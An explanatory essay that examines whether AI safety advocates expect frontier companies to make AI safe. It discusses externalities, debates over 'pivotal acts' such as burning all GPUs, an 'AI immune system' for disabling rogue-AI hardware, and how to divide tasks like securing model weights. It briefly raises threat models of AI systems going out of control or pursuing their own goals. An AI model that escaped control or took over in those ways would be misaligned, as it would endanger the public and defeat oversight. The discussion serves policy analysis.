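# Who is expected to make AI safe: the charge that safety advocates leave it to companies, and what firms, researchers, standards bodies and governments do

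## The charge and the parties it concerns

Critics say that AI safety advocates expect the companies that build AI to save humanity from it. An AI safety advocate is a person or group that argues publicly for reducing severe or catastrophic risk from AI, and some advocates work for those companies. The companies are mainly frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

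AI safety is also an academic field, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes as covering both speculative theory about advanced systems and technical research on systems already in use. Much of the theory concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people want. The technical research consists largely of evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

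The charge can carry two complaints. The first is that people unfairly condemn companies for failing at a job that belongs to everyone. The second is that advocates misplace their trust by leaving too much power with companies that profit from the technology. People may conflate the two because both lead to the demand that somebody else take on more of the work, although the first defends companies and the second attacks them.

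The earliest clear statement of something like this charge appears to be *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), in which the mathematician Andrew Critch faulted a minority of his fellow safety advocates for assuming that one AI company would have to do everything itself. No single text seems to have coined the charge in its present wording.

### Unfair blame

Critch also came closest to complaining on the companies' behalf. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), where "x-safety" means preventing human extinction, he wrote that the world was vilifying OpenAI too much. OpenAI had made its products and opinions public, so critics found it an easier target than other laboratories, and he feared that excessive criticism would teach the rest of the industry to keep quiet. In the same post, though, he wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large models at all.

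The heads of AI companies also presented safety as everyone's job. According to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of others in May 2023 in signing a one-sentence statement. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority".

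Calling AI safety a global priority assigns it to nobody in particular, which complicates the complaint that advocates leave it to companies. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording builds authority, to study 75 safety-related documents from three large chatbot companies. The documents spread responsibility over companies, users and governments, and left accountability unclear. The companies came across as stewards of the technology who called for regulation selectively. The method relies on the reader's judgement, and three companies don't represent the whole industry. Still, the finding shows that "this is everyone's job" can easily serve as an excuse as well as an appeal for help. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* goes further and argues that the industry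 moves responsibility onto individuals, much as talk of personal lifestyle did in the climate change debate.

The complaint about unfair blame is partly right, since no company can regulate its rivals. But it works as a defence only if whoever makes it can say who else should do which part of the job.

### Misplaced trust

Lazar and Nelson (2023) made an early form of the complaint about trust in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* that July. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They noted that many people were turning to the field of AI safety for answers about the new language models. They also wrote that major companies were purportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products.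 The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on such models. As funding arrived and priorities took shape, Lazar and Nelson judged the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and called for a sociotechnical one, which studies a model together with the people, institutions and incentives around it.

They reasoned that when nobody restrains advanced digital technology, people use it to gain "power and profit", which harms human rights, social justice and democracy. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes this passage from the article. Lazar returned to the point at a workshop described by Stanford HAI (2024), saying that setting goals such as safety requires deep technical work and an equally good grasp of incentives and power relations.

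The critics mainly object to a research agenda and to who sets it. They don't go as far as saying that advocates trust companies. To make that claim, a critic has to add the premise that anyone who treats safety as a technical matter hands the work to the owners of the technology. This is plausible when only a few firms can train the models, but it doesn't follow automatically, because universities and government laboratories also work on technical problems.

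People in or near the AI safety movement have put this complaint against it more bluntly. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the most common question its author gets on AI safety posts is why the movement doesn't do more to oppose AI development, for instance by pushing for regulation or being cooler towards friends who take jobs advancing AI. The safety researchers whom the research organisation FAR AI questioned for *Big Picture AI Safety* reached no consensus, but support for the leading companies, and the race that resulted, was among the mistakes they named most often. *AI needs guardrails not industry self rule*, a post on the effective altruism movement's discussion forum, asks why policymakers should trust firms by default to protect the public interest when the firms' own staff dispute their safety standards.

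The parties disagree partly about what AI safety should protect people from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction from AI for more than a decade, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making bank loans fair are different projects and need different names. Nelson replied that work on safe algorithmic systems had always used a broad definition. Definitions also differ in law. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares the White House's Blueprint, which counts discrimination as a safety matter, with SB 1047, a California bill concerned mainly with mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either one and still fail the other. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* adds that no standards body or international organisation has yet supplied a shared formal definition.

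The charge's phrase "save humanity" fits only the narrow sense of safety. In the broad sense, much of the harm arises when a bank, an employer or a welfare office uses a system, and the company that trained the model is less obviously the one that should prevent it.

### What "expect" can mean

Much also depends on what "expect" means. To say that advocates expect companies to solve the problem may mean that advocates think companies ought to solve it, that companies will solve it, or that only companies can. For example, a tenant whose boiler has failed may think the landlord ought to repair it, doubt that he will, and know that any heating engineer could.

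Critch's position in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* is similar. He thought well of OpenAI and wanted a great deal from companies, but he also gave humanity less than a 10% chance of surviving the next 50 years without a major international effort to regulate how people use AI. That estimate is inconsistent with believing that companies will make AI safe, or that only they can.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, take a harsher view of companies but also distinguish duty from prediction. In "Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent", part of the book's online supplement, they credit Amodei with being clear about the dangers. But they call it disingenuous to compare AI with cars and aeroplanes while putting the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe at 10–25%. They hold a chief executive to a duty of candour without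 predicting that he will succeed.

The predictive sense describes what some policymakers and people in the AI industry believe about each other. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they often meet policymakers in Washington who think the companies have their AIs under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. They cite the chief executive of Google, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" but argued that humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. These are anecdotes from people with a case to make, but if they are typical, each side is counting on work that the other isn't doing, even if everyone is sincere.

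The complaints about misplaced trust and unfair blame require different evidence. To support the first, a critic would have to find advocates who predict that companies will succeed, or who think that nobody else can. A quotation in which an advocate demands that OpenAI do better proves neither, because people often make the loudest demands of those they trust least. The second requires evidence of advocates who place the duty on companies alone.

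### Responsibility, blame and externality

Like "expect", "responsible" is ambiguous. It can mean having a duty to see that a task gets done (forward-looking responsibility) or being answerable for harm that has happened (backward-looking responsibility). If a pipe bursts in a block of flats because a plumber botched the joint last year, the plumber is to blame, but the caretaker has to shut off the water despite having done nothing wrong.

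Arguments about AI companies shift between who is to blame and what people should do next. In the replies to *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, one reader separated these two questions during a quarrel over the AI scientist Yann LeCun, and doubted that the first, "Who is blameworthy?", was worth arguing over.

Other replies, about OpenAI, show how hard it is to settle blame. Critch had credited the company's releases with waking the public to the risk. One reader objected that if progress depends mainly on new insights, somebody would have produced a ChatGPT eventually and the public would have woken then, so OpenAI had merely used up, by the reader's rough estimate, three to seven years of possible alignment research. Another answered that most alignment research done before anyone understood language models would have come to nothing, so few useful years were lost. Both arguments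 depend on guesses about what would have happened without OpenAI's releases. The question of who should act now can be answered without settling that dispute, because whoever holds a dangerous model today can secure it either way.

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the person who decides to take it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver at a rising bridge who offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. If he jumped without asking, the danger to the passengers, but not to himself, would be an externality. Similarly, an AI developer's executives would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they have some reason to be careful, but nearly all of the loss would fall on people who had no say.

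A developer may also take a terrible risk because it has misjudged the odds, and better information might correct that mistake. Information alone does little when a developer takes a risk because the harm would fall on others. The usual remedies for that are a tax, a rule or a lawsuit.

The best argument against leaving AI safety to companies alone is externalities. In Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 podcast interview, Critch said the likeliest route to extinction was harm arising from interactions among many competing developers and AI systems. Commercial incentives will solve some alignment problems, since a product that ignores its users is a poor product. But no company earns much by fixing problems that arise among everybody's products, and each can assume that another will do it. In his 2023 post, Critch estimated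 the probability of extinction at about 50% from interactions among systems that each obey their makers and users, and 15–25% from a single system out of control. These are one man's guesses, but if the reasoning behind them is right, most of the danger would remain even if every company did its own part perfectly.

### The parties and their powers

Seven kinds of party share the work of managing AI risk. Two of the government institutes come up often. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models and funds safety research, and CAISSI, called CAISI until 2026, is the US Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards.

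| Party | Powers it has | Powers it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Decide what to train, which safeguards to build in, who gets access and when to stop | Cannot bind a competitor or consent to a risk on the public's behalf |
| Downstream firms, which adapt another company's model or put it into a product | Choose the use, screen the users and watch for harm in service | Usually cannot inspect or change how the developer trained the model |
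| Universities and nonprofits | Study models and publish what a company might prefer to keep quiet | Cannot compel access, and can rarely afford training at the frontier |
| Standards bodies, such as ISO, CEN-CENELEC and NIST | Write technical specifications that laws and contracts can refer to | Cannot make anyone follow them |
| Government institutes, such as UK AISI and CAISSI | Test models with public money and advise the rest of government | Cannot pass laws, and depend on others to act on what they find |
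| Legislators | Require tests, set penalties and create new agencies | Have limited reach abroad and rely on others for technical knowledge |
| Courts | Award damages and order a firm to stop | Must wait for someone to bring a case |

Courts can influence companies before any harm occurs, even though most cases begin afterwards, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* gives the example of seatbelts and airbags, which carmakers installed because of liability rather than by choice. The article also calls for mandatory testing by independent evaluators before release, standardised public reporting of risks and protection for whistleblowers, all of which need a legislature. Liability deters companies less as the possible harm grows, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and nobody would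 be left to sue after an extinction.

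## Checking the charge against what advocates have said

AI safety advocates follow roughly four strategies. Some join or found a company to build AI more safely than its rivals would. Others pressure companies from outside, ask governments for rules, or want development to stop. Many people combine two or more of these strategies, so the categories are better for sorting arguments than for sorting people. Most of the evidence for the charge that advocates leave safety to companies comes from the first group.

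### Building AI from inside a company

Advocates helped start the leading companies. Astral Codex Ten pointed out in 2022 that Shane Legg, an early proponent of AI safety, co-founded DeepMind, and that OpenAI's founders warned about the damage AI could do when they announced it. Anthropic had just raised $580 million, mostly from people convinced by its safety-conscious pitch.

The essay defends this alliance by comparing the companies with whoever would replace them. It argues that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most damage to the ones whose staff care about safety, and would hand the lead to firms that care less. The essayist asks readers to choose between OpenAI reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048, and admits to making up the dates. Advocates would also lose company funding for safety teams, access to the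 latest models and the goodwill of AI researchers. A person can accept this argument without believing that OpenAI will succeed, as long as they think that somebody will build the technology anyway and that OpenAI would take more care than the next in line.

Jacob Coxon described a starker version in September 2026, when he resigned after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post that TheWrap quotes, he explained why people who fear AI still build it. He wrote that many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". That is close to the charge, except that the company's own staff are the ones who expect it to save humanity.

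Coxon thought they were wrong. In a passage reproduced in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), he called it a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He is an imperfect witness to his colleagues' motives. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, though he feared what the pressure to win would do later. But he left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to talk up the company's technology.

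Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, agreed publicly. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. Hubinger confirmed the fear but didn't address Coxon's account of why people stay. Still, his reply makes it hard to say that Anthropic's safety staff are counting on success.

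### The pivotal act

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, came closer than anyone else to endorsing the charge in writing. In 2022 he responded to the objection that a small group shouldn't get so much control over the future. He wrote that a competent worldwide collaboration would ideally steer the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Because no such collaboration exists, he argued, the job of preventing catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be at "ground zero". He also doubted that a committee would do the job well.

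Soares wanted that group to make sure that nobody could destroy the world with AGI, and then to pass the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth, rather than rule the world itself. To show why moral growth matters, he imagined the Romans being able to fix their own morals in place for ever. He gave two reasons for trusting the group. The serious alignment researchers he knew wanted to avoid imposing their own values, and he thought that people competent enough to solve alignment would tend to be sane enough to give power back. These reasons are weaker than his reasons for worrying about the group, because an outsider can't check what those researchers privately want, and plenty of competent people have kept power once they had it.

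Soares assigned the job to developers because he saw nobody else to do it, but he thought that by far the most likely outcome was that humanity would fail at alignment and destroy itself.

Safety advocates use the term "pivotal act" for a single decisive action, usually by one AI project, that ends the danger from all the others. Yudkowsky's example was burning every GPU, the type of chip used to train and run AI models. Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes his argument that any action weak enough to be safe would fail to stop some other laboratory from destroying the world a few months later. Critch couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was advising developers to plan for such an act. Yudkowsky replied that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary these things are.

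Critch had attacked the idea in his April 2022 post on pivotal acts, after hearing the same argument from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it extremely carefully.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects carry on, one of them will probably build an unsafe one.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

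He accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion, which follows only if the company has to do everything itself. Well before a company has AGI, he argued, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

Critch also argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory planning to disable its rivals has to recruit people who are willing to attack other firms' property. Staff change jobs and talk, so the rivals find out. They then fear sabotage, and that the laboratory will destroy the world by mistake while attempting it, so they hurry to reach AGI first and take more risks. Trust breaks down inside the laboratory too, because a chief executive has to wonder whether an employee who would sabotage competitors for the greater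 good might one day leave with the AI on a thumb drive. Once the team has a powerful system, it will also feel pressure to use it before somebody can stop it.

Critch thought humanity should have some way to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but he didn't want AGI developers to plan it.

One reader replied with the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He said the world hasn't banned it despite frightening demonstrations and many ideas for regulating it, and asked why demonstrations of AI would work any better. He also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing its chances of success with those of acting together. He thought a lone project was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how rivals would react.

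Another reader asked what the successful team would do the day after it melted the GPUs. Every government would treat it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories. To prevent that, the team would need an AI able to defeat the world's armed forces, and then it would have to govern or persuade the governments that remained. This seems to mean that a pivotal act doesn't avoid politics, though avoiding it was much of the appeal. Building an AI that could safely do all this may be no easier than persuading governments to begin with.

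Critch had met at least a dozen people who held the view seriously and others who seemed to be half joking. He didn't think they were a majority of the movement, and he was relieved that no successful AI company appeared to agree with them.

### Sharing out the work

In June 2022, Critch set out an alternative. He distinguished a pivotal outcome, a large change that puts humanity on a safer path, from a pivotal act, which is one way to achieve it. Many institutions could achieve the same outcome by each doing a part, which he called a pivotal process.

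Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the devices, built them and installed them in their own territories. Critch considered the process safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and more practical because nobody has reason to panic about one laboratory's intentions. He didn't predict that humanity would manage to coordinate this way.

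Yudkowsky objected that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Another reader, who wrote about hardware security, asked about false alarms and what the system would do if it suspected a rogue AI on Chinese or Russian soil. A third suspected that any system clever enough to detect rogue AI would be complex enough for a rogue AI to hack. These are serious problems with the immune system, but they are at least as serious for a single laboratory's version.

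Another defender of pivotal acts thought Critch was confusing two meanings of "safer". When American regulators blocked Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the lack of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a developer that renounces drastic action becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but may not reduce the overall chance of one. That's a fair reason to keep discussing pivotal acts, though it doesn't show that a company is the right party to carry one out.

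Critch had already explained, in his 2020 interview with the Future of Life Institute, why the work might not fit inside a company. People usually use "safety" for acute harms that happen at one place and time, as when a self-driving car crashes. But humanity could also destroy itself over many years, through the combined effect of AI across many industries, without any single acute event. Preventing that is partly what he would call ethics, meaning principles that let many agents work together without messing things up for each other. He noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential research agenda that Amodei co-wrote, makes sense even to someone who finds the idea of extinction ridiculous. A company could therefore work through such an agenda sincerely and never address the harms that worried Critch most.

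### Pressing companies, asking the state and stopping

Advocates who press companies from outside also demand a lot of them, but for a different reason. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin (2026) called in November for more staff to object loudly, more investigative journalism and more public criticism. He works at 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice. He argued that events are now moving so fast that there often won't be time to wait for legislation. Outrage works partly because many employees want to do the right thing and companies fear losing them.

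Wiblin wants people to put pressure on the companies because he expects them to behave badly without it. By his account, Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally signed off on a detailed case and won it in one particular court. Each order would lapse after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring companies to publish their safety plans.

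Others in the movement criticise the companies' safety policies more generally. A 2024 essay on the effective altruism movement's forum criticised what are now known as frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The essay argued that nobody outside the company can enforce such a policy, and that the company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient. It added that even a safety-minded developer has to behave like any other business to stay at the frontier, because it depends on investors and suppliers of computing power who want a return. It also warned that turning these policies into law would let the companies write the first draft of their own regulation and, worse, that attention to the policies might persuade politicians that the problem was already being dealt with. Some insiders disagree. Hubinger told the interviewer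 for *Big Picture AI Safety* that Conjecture, an AI safety company, was wrong to oppose sensible policies of this kind for not going far enough.

The campaigner Holly Elmore, speaking to the same interviewer, argued for turning to the state. She wanted advocates to inform the public so that the public would push governments to act, and she wanted governments to have emergency powers to order that a dangerous model be isolated. She accused many of her colleagues of an "elite disruptor mindset", in which clever people try to steer AI through private deals, and gave as an example the hope that OpenAI and Anthropic would voluntarily build AI safely. She acknowledged that public campaigning might make AI safety a partisan issue, but thought the risk worth taking.

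Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which according to TheWrap would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Safety advocates applauded the bill. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it a "profound mistake", arguing that China wouldn't stop. Coxon's colleagues gave much the same reason for staying at Anthropic, and both arguments depend on a guess about what a rival would do.

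By 2025, Soares was putting his hopes in governments as well. He and Yudkowsky direct readers of their book to the government interventions that they think have a real chance of averting catastrophe, but they don't trust governments to act unprompted. On the If Anyone Builds It website, where they described engineers and politicians each relying on the other, they also say that a politician who calls for America to win the AI race makes this mistake by assuming that engineers will solve alignment, since otherwise nobody wins. The politician may also mean something milder, such as a race to build better chatbots. An adviser told them in June 2025 that most members of Congress didn't seem to believe companies that openly said they were working on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore make a version of the charge, but against people in power generally.

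### Taking a job at a developer

The dispute over whether safety advocates should work for AI companies is older than Coxon's resignation. After the release of ChatGPT, one critic wrote to 80,000 Hours to complain that its job board recommended jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Some of these jobs were plainly commercial, such as product management and IT support. He wanted the organisation to warn applicants that the companies were racing each other, and feared they would use their safety staff to look responsible and fend off tougher rules. When he published his complaint nine months later, 80,000 Hours had removed one listing and changed little else.

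A reader asked the critic whether he would prefer these companies to spend less on safety, or to hire less worried people for the same jobs. The reader argued that even a researcher with no power learns what is happening at the frontier, may influence colleagues over lunch, and will be in place if internal politics change. The reader added that only an employee can blow the whistle if the company behaves recklessly. The critic replied that his view depended on whistleblowing. If insiders actually did it, their presence might be justified, but he doubted that people who kept waiting for clearer evidence would ever speak up.

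Coxon's resignation partly supports both of them. He could describe Anthropic's reasoning with authority because he had worked there. He had to leave to make his case, though Hubinger's reply shows that a senior employee can say much the same in public and stay. The interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* saw further difficulties, and three thought the movement was too cosy with the big AI companies. Researchers at these companies have an interest in their employer winning, and contracts restrict what some of them may say, sometimes for life.

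The kind of job also matters. The 2024 essay that was scathing about company policies exempted technical safety research, on the grounds that companies want reliable products and so share the researcher's goal. It objected to safety advocates taking policy jobs, where an employer has a strong incentive to prefer proposals that demand little of it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced a move somewhere between these categories. He left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. That work helps determine how a widely used system behaves, and it requires a developer's cooperation.

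In a later essay, the critic who had complained about the job board disputed the belief that somebody else would have built the same thing anyway, which makes building from inside look sensible. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google's leaders didn't invest heavily in it until ChatGPT came out. In his view, the safety-minded people at OpenAI who scaled up its early models helped to create the race that they later cited as their reason for continuing. He conceded that his analysis wasn't balanced, and his estimate that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years is a guess, as is the claim that it would have happened anyway.

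80,000 Hours no longer relies on companies to restrain themselves, if it ever did. Its *Archive* (2026) lists an October episode called "Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own". A month later, Rodriguez (2026), in *It's still up to us in 2027*, urged listeners to change careers because 2027 might be the last year when anyone but the top executives of AI companies could make a difference. She sees a future in which only companies matter as the danger, and wants people to act before it arrives.

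### How widely people held these views

FAR AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* is somewhat more systematic than the evidence so far, which consists of what individuals chose to publish. Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean held 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, asking each roughly the same questions about what would happen, what might prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the movement had made. He chose people for variety and seniority, and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI, the organisation most associated with pivotal acts, was available. He warned that his counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview.

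McLean asked them to imagine that the movement had prevented a catastrophe and to say how. Eight named technical solutions, seven named regulation and six talked about spreading concern for safety among AI developers. With only 17 people, the difference between eight and seven is too small to be meaningful. Three favoured slowing development, and two people said they weren't enthusiastic about regulation. Five of the eight who chose technical solutions had thorough safety tests in mind, which McLean noted companies could use voluntarily or regulators could require. These answers don't fit the charge that the movement leaves everything to companies.

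A few answers fit the charge. One interviewee suggested that if the first five or so AGI systems were aligned well enough, they might stop a sixth from seizing power, which would make everyone's safety depend on the first developers. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, was sceptical. Five people thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad, and Filan compared it to finding that people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

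Three interviewees also said that the movement had historically underestimated what the public and governments could do. In McLean's summary, most people in AI safety long considered policy a dead end and thought they could only solve the technical problems themselves and hope that whoever built the first AGI would use the solutions. If those recollections are accurate, the charge once described much of the movement fairly well. However, they come from three people looking back critically after governance work had become popular.

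A team of academics studied the field's culture through four of its activities: building a community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, doing safety research and running prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and that large donations had helped spread its ideas. To illustrate, they imagined a student who gets interested through a campus group, takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research in the evenings.

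The example of the imaginary student shows how a movement can supply a company with staff without anyone deciding that companies should be in charge. But the academics also found members throughout universities and policy organisations. They described how the community forms its beliefs and didn't measure how many members trust companies. Their work therefore gives more support to the complaint that advocates are too close to the industry than to the claim that advocates depend on the industry.

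### Which sense of "expect" the record supports

The table applies the three meanings of "expect" to the people who came closest to the charge and to some of those who rejected it.

| Whose view | Companies ought to do it | Companies will succeed | Only companies can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares in 2022 | Yes, for want of anyone better | No, failure is most likely | In practice yes, since no competent collaboration exists |
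| Anthropic staff, as Coxon describes them | Yes, their own company must | Not stated, and Hubinger says there is no plan yet | Nobody else will do it responsibly |
| Astral Codex Ten in 2022 | Careful companies should keep their lead | Not claimed | No, since rules, standards and treaties might help |
| Critch | Only their share | Not without outside regulation | No |
| Wiblin in 2026 | Yes, under pressure | Not if left alone | No, but laws may come too late |
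| Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 | They should not be racing to build it | No | No, governments must intervene |

Nobody in this record, including people who work for the companies, predicts that the companies will succeed. If the charge is that advocates naively trust the industry, it has little support.

A minority of advocates have held that only companies can do the job: Soares in 2022, the dozen or more people Critch met who were serious about pivotal acts, and Anthropic's staff, if Coxon described them correctly. They believed this because they were pessimistic about everyone else. That pessimism can be partly self-fulfilling, because each group that founds a company in the belief that no one else will act responsibly gives existing companies another competitor to stay ahead of.

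Many advocates do think that companies have a duty to make their own products safe, but so do most people who want companies regulated.

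## Deciding who should carry a task

A company's duty to make its own products safe covers only part of managing AI risk. Someone also has to protect models from theft, check companies' claims about them, and write and enforce the rules. People usually give one of five reasons for assigning such a task to a particular party: it is able to do the task, it causes the risk, it has a duty to act, it can do the task most cheaply, or it has the right to decide for everyone else.

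### Five tests

It makes sense to give a task only to a party that can do it. Only a developer can change how it trains a model, and only a legislature can make testing compulsory. But often many people could do the same task, so capability alone doesn't settle who should do it. If a child is struggling in the sea, a dozen swimmers on the beach may be able to reach her, but rescuing her is the lifeguard's job.

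A lifeguard has a duty to rescue people because she took a job that includes it. Duties can also come from a law, a contract or a promise. Asking who already has a duty is less useful in a new industry, where legislators haven't yet assigned many and a company may have met all its legal obligations only because it has so few.

If causation decides who carries a task, it falls to whoever created the danger, which is why people expect a factory to clean up a river it has polluted. But a party can contribute to harm without creating the danger. A regulator that ignores a warning, for example, may let the harm happen.

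Lawyers and economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose sparks from trains burn £20,000 of a farmer's crops each year. The railway could prevent the fires by fitting spark guards for £2,000 a year, or the farmer could prevent the loss by leaving the strip beside the track unplanted, which would cost him £5,000. The railway is the least-cost avoider, and if a court makes it pay for the fires, it will fit the guards, because £2,000 is less than £20,000. If the guards cost £8,000, the farmer would be the least-cost avoider, even though the sparks would still come from the trains.

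Comparing precautions to find the least-cost avoider only works if they prevent the same harm. Reading a warning takes an AI user almost no effort, but that doesn't make users the least-cost avoiders of a cyberattack that no warning would stop.

Legitimacy matters when a task involves imposing risks or restrictions on people who haven't agreed to them. The small group that Soares imagined in 2022 could have stopped other AI projects, but nobody had authorised it to. An elected government has a better claim to make such decisions, but only for its own citizens, and AI's risks cross borders.

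### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 that so many officials contribute to what a government does that it's hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. He called this the "problem of many hands", and it also arises with AI. Suppose a fraudster uses an AI app to empty pensioners' bank accounts. One company trained the model, another built the app and left out a filter, a third rented them the servers, a bank let the payments through, and a regulator didn't answer complaints. Each can truthfully say that the fraud would have failed if one of the others had done better.

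The problem also arises before any harm occurs, because each party can hope that another will act. De, Lima and Zou found that chatbot companies spread responsibility this way in their safety documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which so many people share responsibility that nobody really has it. They think sharing can help, since several independent safeguards protect people better than one. But that benefit disappears if each party relaxes because the others are there. The usual remedy is to name one party for each task beforehand and another to check that it does the work.

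### Protecting a model's weights from a foreign state

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove the developer's safeguards. An ordinary criminal might try to reach them with a stolen password. A foreign intelligence service can also bribe or threaten employees, exploit software flaws that nobody else knows about, or tamper with equipment before the developer receives it.

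The table applies the five tests to three parties that might have the job of preventing such a theft.

| Test | Developer | Government | Standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Controls the servers and who can use them, but can't match an intelligence service | Knows more about foreign spies and can deter them, but doesn't run the servers | Can describe good security, but can't defend anything |
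| Causation | Created the weights and chose how many copies to keep | Didn't create them, but may fail to warn or help | Contributes little, unless a weak standard gives false comfort |
| Duty | Owes care to its customers and investors, and must obey any security law | Has a basic duty to protect the country from hostile states | Has to write sound specifications |
| Cost | Can limit copies and access cheaply | Can share intelligence that it already gathers | Can work out the requirements once for everybody |
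| Legitimacy | May set rules for its own staff and premises | May investigate people and retaliate abroad, within the law | May advise, but has no mandate from the public |

The thief is most to blame, but nobody can rely on a hostile state to prevent its own theft. Among the other parties, causation favors assigning the task to the developer, while duty and legitimacy mainly favor the government. Capability and cost favor giving each of them different parts of the work. The standards body seems the wrong choice on most of the tests, but having it define adequate security would take the least total effort, because otherwise every developer has to work out a definition separately.

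It therefore makes sense to divide the task. The developer can secure its systems, the government can warn it about attackers and help vet people with access, and the standards body can specify how strong the security should be. But someone still has to make sure the developer pays for that security. Saeri and colleagues point out that the cost would put the developer at a competitive disadvantage, while the safety benefits would go largely to others. Of these three parties, only the government can force the developer to spend enough.

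This makes the government responsible for the whole arrangement, although the developer does most of the daily work. It also creates a new danger, because officials with access to a company's security systems could use it to take control of the model. The legitimacy test therefore applies both to whether a government should protect the weights and to how it does so.

### What 272 experts thought

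Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assign responsibility for a broad set of 24 AI risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which panel members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Experts rated responsibility only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 of them judged each risk.

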